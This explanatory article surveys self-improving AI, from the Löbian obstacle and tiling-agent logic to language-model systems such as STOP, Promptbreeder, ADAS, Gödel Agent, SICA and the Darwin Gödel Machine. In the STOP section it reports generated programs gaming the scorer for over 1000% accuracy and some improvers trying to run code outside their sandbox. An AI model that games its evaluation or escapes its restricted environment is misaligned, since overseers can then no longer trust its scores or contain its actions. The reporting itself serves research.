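Suppose a program runs a boiler and opens a valve only after finding a proof in T that the pressure will stay below a limit. Its proposed successor follows the same rule but searches faster. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that it will open a valve only if T proves that doing so is safe. But the parent needs to prove that the successor will open a valve only if doing so is in fact safe.

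An engineer who trusts T would see little difference between "T proves that opening valve 3 is safe" and "opening valve 3 is safe". But if T proved that the first statement implies the second, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove the second. The same holds for every other valve, including any that would blow up the boiler if opened.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the obstacle for a more general agent. The agent has a fallback action, which could be to do nothing, and an untrusted component called the suggester, which proposes an action with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback. If everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse than its fallback.

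Now the suggester proposes that the agent replace itself with a successor of the same design. A proof that this is acceptable can combine three claims:

- The value of the replacement is the average value of what the successor will do, taken over everything it might observe.
- The successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's fallback.
- The successor never does worse than its own fallback.

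Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove the claims about the average and the two fallbacks, which concern the environment. The remaining claim causes the trouble. The code shows that the successor will take either its fallback or an action that T proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the action actually is at least as good, the parent needs the soundness statement for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

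The obstacle does not arise when the parent can see the successor's proof, because the parent can check the proof and draw the conclusion itself. But *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that if a parent could work out in advance what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a smarter successor from general facts about it, without computing its actions.

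A real successor can only search for proofs up to some length, but this doesn't help much. For a given limit, T can prove the soundness statement by checking every proof up to that length, which either turns up a proof of φ or shows that none of them proves φ. By doing this, the parent carries out the successor's search itself.

A general argument that covers all large limits at once is subject to a bounded version of Löb's theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to show that two copies of a game-playing program will cooperate. The program cooperates if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent will cooperate. The bounded theorem implies that, for every sufficiently large k, both copies find such a proof and cooperate.

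### The procrastination paradox

A designer could add the missing soundness statements by extending T with axioms that assert the soundness of the extended theory itself, but that theory would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares describe what an agent might do with such a theory.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

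An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete this argument, because it cannot show that what it proves at the next step will be true, so it presses the button. This is why Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as what solves the procrastination paradox in ZFC. Any way around the obstacle has to permit safe rewrites without permitting endless delay.

### What this means for the Gödel machine

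Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a version of their agent whose fallback is to continue with its present program. The machine's target theorem is that switching to a new program has higher utility than continuing with the present one, and the Löbian obstacle affects both sides of this comparison.

If the machine switches, the new program may act on proofs from the same axioms, and the machine cannot show in general that their conclusions will be true. If it waits, the present program will keep acting on such proofs too. The axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so the machine cannot rule out that its searcher will find a contradiction and use it to "prove" a target theorem for an arbitrary rewrite. By luck, that rewrite might be the best possible program. The machine's only upper bound on the value of waiting is therefore the highest utility that any program could reach.

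The Löbian obstacle does not refute Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, under which switching is better than waiting if the machine has proved a target theorem. The obstacle limits how often the machine can prove a target theorem, but the Global Optimality Theorem would hold even if the machine never managed to rewrite itself.

But the machine cannot use the theorem to approve a successor of its own kind. The theorem's proof relies on the claim that if waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, so the machine could not prove it. This assumes that the machine's axioms prove only truths, which a person outside the system can accept but the machine cannot derive from those axioms.

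The machine can still prove that some rewrites are improvements. In Schmidhuber's lever example, each press earns a reward, but the current program is stuck in a long set-up phase. If pressing at every step earns the maximum possible reward, a program that waits cannot make up for the presses it misses, even through a lucky accident. The machine can prove this without relying on any later proof.

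The faster sorting routine is harder to justify than it first seemed. The argument for it was that the machine will find the same later rewrites with or without the change, because the searcher stays the same. To prove this, the machine would have to follow both futures closely enough to show that they lead to the same rewrites. Otherwise it cannot rule out that only the old version would find a false proof that happens to help. A new proof searcher is even harder to justify, because it is meant to find proofs that the old one would have missed.

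Fallenstein and Soares show that their own method of justifying rewrites fails for Gödel machines. They do not show that every method must fail.

### Successors with different theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness statements for everything Tₙ can prove. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the soundness statements for T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on.

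After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T₀. It can still take ordinary actions but can no longer use this argument to approve a successor. The rewrites have also weakened its theory. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, which T₆ cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. Combining all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … gives a theory Tω that contains the soundness statements for every Tₙ, but the successor still has to use one particular Tₙ. If it uses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, it has a million rewrites left. Theories beyond Tω do not remove the limit either, because they are indexed by infinite numbers (ordinals), and no sequence of ordinals can descend forever.

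Fallenstein found an infinite sequence in which each Tₙ proves the soundness of Tₙ₊₁, so the index goes up with every rewrite. This works only for statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ(ℓ) for any given ℓ. "Up to time ℓ, the AI has not destroyed the world" can serve as ψ(ℓ) if the environment is computable. "Somebody presses the button at some time" does not have this form, so the sequence does not support the argument for endless delay.

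The agent's goal has to fit the same form. Fallenstein and Soares achieve this by discounting later rewards. If each step counts half as much as the one before, and the first counts 1, everything after the first ten steps adds at most 1/512. The agent can then compare two futures by checking finite periods and allowing for the most that later rewards could add. This excludes goals that do not depend on timing, such as getting the button pressed eventually. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) used a similar proof to show that agents can approve similar successors in environments described by causal graphs with a certain structure.

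Parametric polymorphism lets all generations share one theory. The theory includes a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number and a weakened soundness axiom. Under this axiom, if the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose every agent acts only after proving that its action keeps things safe for κ steps. Using the weakened axiom, the parent can conclude that its successor's actions will be safe for κ − 1 steps. The parent checks the step before the successor takes over, which makes κ steps in total, so building the successor meets the parent's requirement for acting. Since κ could be any whole number, the guarantee covers every finite period. However, goals must refer to a period of κ steps, and the guarantee does not cover goals without a deadline.

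Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later applied a variant, model polymorphism, in a 2015 paper on HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers this paper.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a predicate meaning "assertible" to the theory, which can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. An agent that accepts assertibility as sufficient justification can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory. However, the theory has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. The agent learns that its successor's actions will be assertibly safe, but the designer may have wanted to know whether they will be safe.

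### Probabilities instead of proofs

Few practical agents reason by formal proof, and a coding agent that accepts rewrites based on tests does not need the missing soundness statements. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that their model is unrealistic, but defend it by arguing that a self-improving system would probably use formal logic to reach very high confidence in a successor's code, and that similar problems are likely to appear in other frameworks.

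Probability looks like a natural way out. In Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, the starting point is an observation that Stuart Armstrong made in 2013: Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. Their reflection principle says that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

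if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

They proved that a coherent assignment P with this property exists. For example, there is a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, the principle would give "P(H) < 1" probability 1. Since that sentence is equivalent to H, P(H) would also be 1, which is a contradiction. Therefore P(H) = 1, and H is false even though P gives it probability 1. P also gives probability 1 to "P(H) > 0.999" and to the same claim with any other number below 1. P thus tolerates self-reference by describing its own values to any desired precision, but not exactly.

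Demski and colleagues note that this system is not computationally feasible. According to Fallenstein and Soares, Fallenstein showed that the button problem (the procrastination paradox) also affects it, in almost the same form as it affects proof-based agents.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes how a program can assign probabilities to logical sentences and improve them as it runs longer. These probabilities can be treated as prices in a market for the sentences. They form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

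Such an inductor has a self-trust property. Let Pₙ be its probabilities on day n, and let f(n) be a later day. Then, roughly,

Pₙ(φ | P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p.

For example, suppose the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that a certain program will eventually stop. Conditional on its assigning the claim more than 90% next year, the probability it assigns now should be about 90% or more. The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold p with a gradual one to avoid sentences like H.

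The symbol ≳ is a large qualification, because it means the inequality only has to hold approximately as n grows without limit. As Demski and colleagues point out, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The property also concerns the inductor's own later beliefs, so it does not show that a redesigned successor will choose good actions. Demski and Martín Soto tried to build a decision-making agent on logical induction but did not produce a tiling theorem.

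*Understanding Trust* therefore begins with agents that maximise expected utility and leaves most problems of limited computation for later. The agents follow updateless decision theory, meaning they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

One version of the agent chooses its whole policy at once, so it never has to trust a later decision. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, any policy that includes self-modification has the same utility as one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

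Another version of the agent decides separately for each observation, and knows only that its later decisions will follow the same rule. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but the proof requires much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change the response to only one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of a later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you know the move. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

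These theorems establish stability, but a self-improving agent needs a reason to accept a successor that is *better* than itself. Demski and colleagues also suspect that some limits on self-modification will remain even in realistic theorems. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.

Other recent work weakens what the agent has to know or guarantee. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that don't always know whether they know something. This blocks line 1 of the proof above, which assumes that if a statement has a proof, it can be proved to have one. Löb's theorem is then no longer derivable. The model suits agents that form beliefs from evidence, but not agents that rely on formal proof, since a program that has found a proof can always check it.

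*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) starts from the limits of computation and reaches a similar restriction, allowing only a finite set of proposals and a bounded evaluation of each. Neither condition guarantees anything about what a successor does after the evaluation period, including which successors it approves.

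## Early language-model programs that rewrite themselves

Between 2023 and April 2025, several research groups built programs in which a language model rewrites part of the code or text that controls how the model is used. All of these programs test changes instead of proving that they help. Five of them lead up to the Darwin Gödel Machine. These five differ in what the model edits, whether the editing procedure can itself change, and which earlier versions a later edit can start from. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so their scores are useful mainly for comparisons within each paper.

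### Improving the improver

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch et al., 2023) starts from a short program called the seed improver (I). It takes a utility function u, a solution s (itself a program) and a language model L. It asks L for several better versions of s, scores them with u, and returns the best one, s′ = I(u, s, L).

An improver is also a program, so it can serve as the solution s. This requires a score for improvers, called the meta-utility:

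û(I) = the average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks, each with its own u and s.

For example, if an improver produces a program with 60% accuracy on one task and a program with 50% accuracy on another, its meta-utility is 55%. Each round of STOP then computes

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The current improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve and the meta-utility as the score. The model's weights stay the same.

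The main test task was learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each with a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new instances rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used known search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One improver kept the three best solutions and alternated between refining them and trying something new.

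Zelikman and colleagues then applied an improver from the parity experiment, unchanged, to five other tasks. It beat the seed improver on all five, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem.

Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. The seed improver had scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), so a good starting score did not mean a model could improve the improver.

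Some of the GPT-3.5 failures show why self-improvement is harder than an ordinary programming task. One kind of improver replaced random bits of text in a few lines of its input, which often left a short task solution intact but damaged the improver's longer code. Another kind returned its input unchanged. It can score best if most of its rivals make their inputs worse, but it then returns its own code unchanged too, and progress ends. STOP keeps only one improver at each step, so it can't go back to an earlier one. Zelikman and colleagues list this as a limitation, but note that an improver could maintain a population of solutions inside its own code.

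The tests could also be exploited. One generated program returned its predictions in an unexpected array shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1000%. In a separate trial, Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 new versions of the seed improver, and 0.42% of them tried to run code outside their restricted environment.

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, applied a similar idea to prompts. Promptbreeder evolves a population of 50 units. Each unit usually contains two task-prompts, which tell the model how to solve a problem, and a mutation-prompt, which tells it how to rewrite a task-prompt. One of the initial mutation-prompts was simply "Make a variant of the prompt." If P is a task-prompt and M a mutation-prompt, the new task-prompt is

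P′ = LLM(M + P),

where + joins the two texts. To change the mutation-prompt, Promptbreeder uses a further instruction H, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", and computes

M′ = LLM(H + M).

It immediately applies the new mutation-prompt, M′, to the unit's task-prompt and scores the resulting task-prompt on a random batch of 100 training questions. M′ gets no score of its own, so it survives if the task-prompts it produces do well. H and the procedure that combines the prompts stay fixed.

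At each step, Promptbreeder compares two units and overwrites the worse one with a mutated copy of the better one. A weak unit can survive as long as it is compared only with weaker ones. Promptbreeder also keeps a list of the best prompts from each unit's history. One of its nine mutation operators asks the model to continue this list, so old prompts can influence new ones without returning to the population.

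On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% with the PaLM 2-L model and no worked examples. The best result from OPRO, a competing method with a fixed mutation-prompt, was 80.2%. Promptbreeder's winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Fernando and colleagues also removed the self-referential parts one at a time, and nearly every removal lowered the scores. The most valuable part was the step that rewrites the problem description when the population is first created. The gains therefore depend less on repeatedly improving the mutation-prompts than readers might expect from the term "self-referential".

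### An archive with a fixed author

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) extended the search from prompts to whole agents and kept every agent it produced. In its algorithm, Meta Agent Search, a meta agent based on GPT-4 writes a Python function that defines a new agent. The function can contain any combination of prompts, model calls and control logic. A framework of fewer than 100 lines supplies basic operations, such as querying a model.

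The archive starts with hand-designed agents, for example one that asks the model to reason step by step. Each iteration then works as follows:

1. The meta agent receives the archive, including the code and scores of earlier agents, and a request for an "interestingly new" design.
2. It describes an idea, writes the code, and reviews its proposal twice for novelty and mistakes.
3. The new agent attempts a set of validation questions. If the code fails, the meta agent gets up to five chances to repair it.
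4. The agent enters the archive with its score, whether or not it beats the others.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes this as a loop that selects context from the archive, samples an agent, evaluates it and adds it to the archive. The meta agent sees the earlier designs together, so it can build on any of them or combine several, and no rule designates a parent.

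On MGSM, a multilingual maths benchmark, the best agent found in 30 iterations scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. Both used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 34.6% and 31.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for those questions, and that a better scaffold cannot supply it.

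Some designs carried over to other models. On small puzzles from the ARC benchmark, where the task is to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, an agent found with GPT-3.5 scored 48.3% when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent on the same model.

The ARC experiment also offers evidence of stepping stones. Its best agent used an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, which had not given high scores at the time. An archive should make such combinations possible. But this evidence comes from the history of a search, and a greedy search might have found an equally good agent by another route.

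The meta agent never changes. It writes programs that answer questions, and a program that is better at maths does not help the meta agent write the next one. Hu and colleagues point out that the meta agent is also an agent, so the same search could in principle improve it, but they leave this to future work.

### Agents that edit their own code

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, removed the separation between the meta agent and the agent it improves. They write π for the part that solves the task and I for the part that makes improvements. In a system like ADAS, I is fixed and only π changes. In Gödel Agent, both change:

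πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g),

where rₜ is the latest score and g is a goal stated in words.

The agent makes these changes while it is running, by a technique called monkey patching. A Python program looks up a function by its name each time it calls it, so assigning a new function to the name changes what later calls do:

```
def solve(question):
    return ask_model(question)

def solve_by_vote(question):
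    answers = [ask_model(question) for _ in range(5)]
    return most_common(answers)

solve = solve_by_vote
```

After the last line, any part of the program that calls `solve` gets the most common of five answers, without a restart.

Gödel Agent starts with four basic actions. It can read its own code from memory, test its current performance, replace code, and begin another round of improvement. If it replaces its main function while that function is running, the old code keeps running. The main function therefore calls itself for each new round, and each call uses the latest version.

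With GPT-3.5, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% on MGSM, compared with 53.4% for Meta Agent Search. On the three other benchmarks, it led by 0.3 to 1.5 points, and the margins of error overlapped. A version without restrictions reached 90.6% on MGSM, but mainly because the agent began to call stronger models such as GPT-4o, so the higher score is weak evidence that it had become better at designing agents.

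Yin and colleagues also ran 100 optimisation trials on MGSM. Performance fell temporarily in 92 of them, and 14 ended below the starting score. Another 4% of trials terminated unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it needed for further improvement. Many of the temporary falls could be mistakes that the agent later repaired rather than stepping stones. Removing the mechanism that passes error messages to the next round lowered the MGSM score from 64.2% to 49.4%.

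Gödel Agent is named after the Gödel machine and, like it, can change the code that makes its improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups it with Hyperagents, a 2026 system, for this reason. Unlike the Gödel machine, Gödel Agent has no proof searcher, so nothing stops it from making a harmful change.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, argue that Gödel Agent is not a general coding agent, because it has special tools for changing small parts of itself and was tested on question answering. Their system, SICA, can edit its entire Python codebase with the tools it uses for other programming tasks. A better file editor therefore helps it both on benchmark tasks and when it next modifies itself.

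SICA stores every agent it produces, together with the benchmark results. Each iteration evaluates the newest agent and then picks the best agent so far. This agent looks through the archive, chooses an improvement, and writes the next version, using its own code as the base. "Best" refers to a utility that combines score, cost and time for each task:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s).

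Costs above $10 count as $10, times above 300 seconds count as 300, and a timeout halves the result. Cost and speed matter a lot in this formula. An agent that gave up instantly at no cost would score 0.5. An agent that spends $2 and 150 seconds per task gets 0.325 from the cost and time terms, so it must solve 35% of the tasks to reach the same score.

The main run had 15 iterations, cost about $7,000 and mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% at iteration 14 and was 51% at the end. On 50 LiveCodeBench problems, which resemble competitive programming, its score went from 65% to 71%. Early on, the agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon wrote itself tools for smaller edits. At iteration 9 it added a tool that finds where a name is defined in Python code.

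The rise on SWE-bench is large, but the individual scores are noisy. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the scores at iterations 12, 13 and 14 were 44%, 27% and 53%. The same tasks also helped select the agent to continue from, which favours agents that scored well by chance. Robeyns and colleagues add that the five-minute limit probably lowered the first scores, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing.

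In a second experiment, on competition maths and graduate-level science, SICA barely improved. Its starting agent could pass questions to o3-mini, a reasoning model that scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks by itself. The whole system averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

### From five systems to one gap

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, places SICA under "iteration-based evolution", apart from the methods that search with an archive. This fits because SICA stores all its past agents but searches greedily, continuing only from the one with the highest utility. After a failed edit, that may be an older agent. In the earlier four-design example, SICA would store the weak design B and could borrow ideas from it, but would not continue from B while a better agent existed.

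Robeyns and colleagues report that, as one would expect from such a search, the agent's first ideas strongly influenced its later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. A run that began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to produce more poor ideas.

| System | What it edits | What makes the edits | What it keeps | Where the next edit starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
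| STOP | The improver's code | The current improver | One improver | The current improver |
| Promptbreeder | Task-prompts and mutation-prompts | A fixed procedure that uses the evolving mutation-prompts | 50 units and a list of past best prompts | Usually the better of two units |
| ADAS (Meta Agent Search) | The function that defines an agent | A fixed meta agent | Every agent and its score | Any designs in the archive |
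| Gödel Agent | Its running code, including the improvement code | The running agent | The current program | The current program |
| SICA | Its whole codebase | The best agent so far | Every agent and its results | The agent with the highest utility |

Yin and colleagues write that Gödel Agent can revert to an earlier algorithm when performance declines. Since it can rewrite its improvement code, it could in principle also build an archive for itself. But Yin and colleagues describe no search that chooses among stored versions, and they list genetic algorithms as a possible future addition.

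None of the five systems combined an agent that edits itself with a search that can branch from any earlier version, including one with a low score. ADAS had an archive but no self-editing, and SICA had both but always continued from the top scorer. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), published a month after SICA, combined self-editing with this kind of search. It restricted self-editing more than Gödel Agent did in one respect, because its agents could not change the code that maintains the archive and selects the parents.

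## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of self-modifying coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with one simple coding agent and grows an archive of its descendants. Each descendant is a copy of an earlier agent with one change that the earlier agent made itself. Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI released the system in May 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The system replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with Darwinian selection, testing variants after they are created.

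### One iteration

An outer program runs the search. In each iteration:

1. It picks a parent from the archive by a weighted draw.
2. It takes a task that the parent failed and passes the record to a second model, OpenAI's o1. The record contains the parent's source code, the log of its attempt, the patch it produced, the hidden tests and their results.
3. o1 summarises what went wrong, lists possible improvements to the agent, chooses one, and writes it up as a feature request.
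4. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own repository, which becomes the child.
5. The child attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
6. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score, even if that score is lower than its parent's. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

A low score does not exclude a child, so a design like B in the earlier four-design example would survive. The last step also does not check whether a child differs from the agents already in the archive, so ten near-copies of one design would all get in. MAP-Elites would keep only the best of them.

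In the main text, Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as analysing its own logs and proposing the next feature. Their appendix explains that o1 does this, using a prompt that stays the same throughout the search. The parent then implements o1's proposal. They chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, and they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do this itself. The prompt contains a good deal of human advice, including a request for one improvement that would help on any repository and warnings against loops that might never end and workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that in systems of this kind, each edit is also based on a single attempt at a single task.

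o1 sees the hidden tests, which creates a possible leak, since a feature request could include hints about the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of hard-coded solutions. The prompt also forbids proposals that fit only one repository or one bug.

The agent can change its prompts, its tools and the order in which it does things, but not the frozen foundation model or the outer program, which selects parents and maintains the archive. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, the outer program is a separate file from the agent. They left the outer program fixed because their computing budget was limited, and testing a new selection rule would require running a whole search, which takes about two weeks.

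### How the search picks a parent

The draw favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent has the weight

w = sigmoid(10 × (score − 0.5)) / (1 + children),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the score is the share of benchmark tasks solved, and "children" counts only the children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible.

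Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Score | Children | Sigmoid | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 26% |
| Y | 0.3 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 62% |
| Z | 0.2 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 12% |

X is by far the best agent, but the search has already produced nine working children from it, so Y is more than twice as likely as X to be selected next. If the formula ignored children, X would have a 75% chance of selection, Y 18% and Z 7%.

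The sigmoid gives differences between weak agents more effect than differences between strong ones. Moving from a score of 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the weight by 2.5, while moving from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies it by less than 1.5. No weight is zero, so the search can return to any agent, but an agent with a 1% chance per draw still has a 45% chance of never being selected in a search of 80 iterations.

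Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1 / (1 + children) a "novelty bonus", but it depends on how often the search has built on an agent, not on how unusual the agent is. It also applies to individual agents and not to families, so an agent can get more weight than a parent that scored higher. In the four-design example, A scored 20%, its children B and D scored 15% and 25%, and only B led to the much better design C. Before C is created, the weights are 0.016 for A, 0.029 for B and 0.076 for D, which gives B a 24% chance of being selected.

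Now suppose D has nine working children that each score 20%. D's own weight drops to 0.008, but each child has a weight of 0.047 because it has no children of its own. The chance of drawing D or one of its children is now 91%, up from 63% for D alone, and B's chance falls to 6%. The rule thus discourages repeated edits of one agent, but most draws can still go to one branch of the tree.

### The tests and the scores of 2025

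Zhang and colleagues ran one search on SWE-bench Verified and another on Polyglot, each for 80 iterations with one new agent per iteration. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024, whenever they edited themselves and during the SWE-bench tests. For the Polyglot tests, Zhang and colleagues used o3-mini, partly to avoid Claude's rate limits.

Running every child on a full benchmark would have been too expensive, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tested them in stages. On SWE-bench, a child first attempted 10 tasks, mainly to check that it could edit code at all. If it could, it attempted 50 more. If it solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two agents in the archive, it attempted another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a child that solved more than 40% of the first 10 tasks went on to a set of 50.

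On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best agent found. On the 50-task Polyglot subset, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues then ran the starting and best Polyglot agents on all 225 exercises, the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%, respectively.

The starting agent did equally well on the subset and the full set, but the best agent scored more than 7 points lower on the full set. Some drop is normal, because the search chose this agent for its score on the subset, and that favours lucky agents, as in SICA's run. Its score on the full set corresponds to 69 solved exercises. If 19 of them were again from the subset, the agent solved 50 of the other 175, or about 29%. That is still roughly double the starting agent's rate, so most of the improvement holds on exercises that were not used in the selection.

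There is no such check for SWE-bench. The 200 tasks used there come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and 153 of them concern the web framework Django. The best evidence that this didn't make the test unusually easy is that OpenHands, a hand-built agent running on the same Claude model, scored 51.0% on the 200 tasks and 53.0% on the whole benchmark. In April 2025, OpenHands was the highest-ranked open-source entry whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The DGM therefore roughly matched the best open agent of its time, having started from an agent with two basic tools. Closed commercial agents scored higher on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent clearly beat Aider, the open-source agent whose developer maintains that benchmark.

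All these scores are from 2025 and were achieved with models that have long been superseded. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later searches that reached 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Those searches used different models, so comparing their scores with the 2025 ones doesn't show how much better their search methods are.

### What the agents added to themselves

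The starting agent could only view whole files, and could only change a file by rewriting all of it. One of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent added the option to view a range of lines. Another, which produced agent number 24, swapped the old editing command for one that replaces a given passage with new text. If the passage doesn't occur in the file, or occurs more than once, the command makes no change and reports the problem. Many of the later agents in the archive descend from number 24.

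The same request can lead to very different code. Another agent meant to get finer editing received a more ambitious tool, with more ways to fail. It had separate modes for lines and single tokens, and it checked the surrounding text before saving anything. Zhang and colleagues report that these differences in implementation can have a large effect on the score. The archive lets the search try several versions of one idea, which they consider an advantage.

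One of the changes to the workflow made the agent inspect its own patch before submitting it. If the patch was empty or changed only test files, the agent reset the repository and tried again, up to three attempts in total, with a note in the prompt about what had gone wrong. This crude check looked for test folders only at the start of a file's path, so it counted test files deeper in the project as source code. But it caught a real type of failure, in which the agent writes tests for a bug without fixing it.

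Later versions generated several solutions and asked a model to pick the best. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary for general readers, also mentions a history of earlier attempts and why they failed.

Editing by text replacement, retries and ranking were already familiar to people who build coding agents, and were probably described in the training data of o1 and Claude. The achievement is that the search found a working combination without a person choosing among the edits. Some of the gain comes from doing more work per task, because three attempts and a ranking step take more computation than a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the first one, although some expensive agents scored lower than cheaper ones. An informative additional comparison would give the starting agent the same budget per task, for instance by letting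 it try three times.

### How much the archive contributes

To find out which parts of the design matter, Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the search with one part changed:

| Version | Who edits the parent | Where the next edit starts | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The parent itself | Any agent, by weighted draw | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement | Always the starting agent | Any agent, by weighted draw | 39.0% | 28.0% |
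| Greedy | The parent itself | The best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The parent itself | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the main text, the argument for the archive rests on the last row, where the search without an archive gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. But unlike greedy search, this version continues from the latest agent that can still edit code, even when that agent is worse than the one before. In the four-design example, it would accept the weak design B and could go on to C, which greedy search can't do. It would also accept any other bad edit and have no way to return to an earlier agent, so it might find C and then spoil it with the next edit.

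The last row shows that a search needs some way to undo its mistakes. An archive provides one, but so does always returning to the best agent. The greedy version, which Zhang and colleagues describe in the appendix as a replication of SICA's approach, uses that rule and scored 39.7% on SWE-bench. The full DGM scored 27 points higher than the version without an archive. Returning to the best agent recovers almost 17 of those points, and the ability to branch from weaker agents accounts for the remaining 10. On Polyglot, the corresponding gains are 16 and 8 points.

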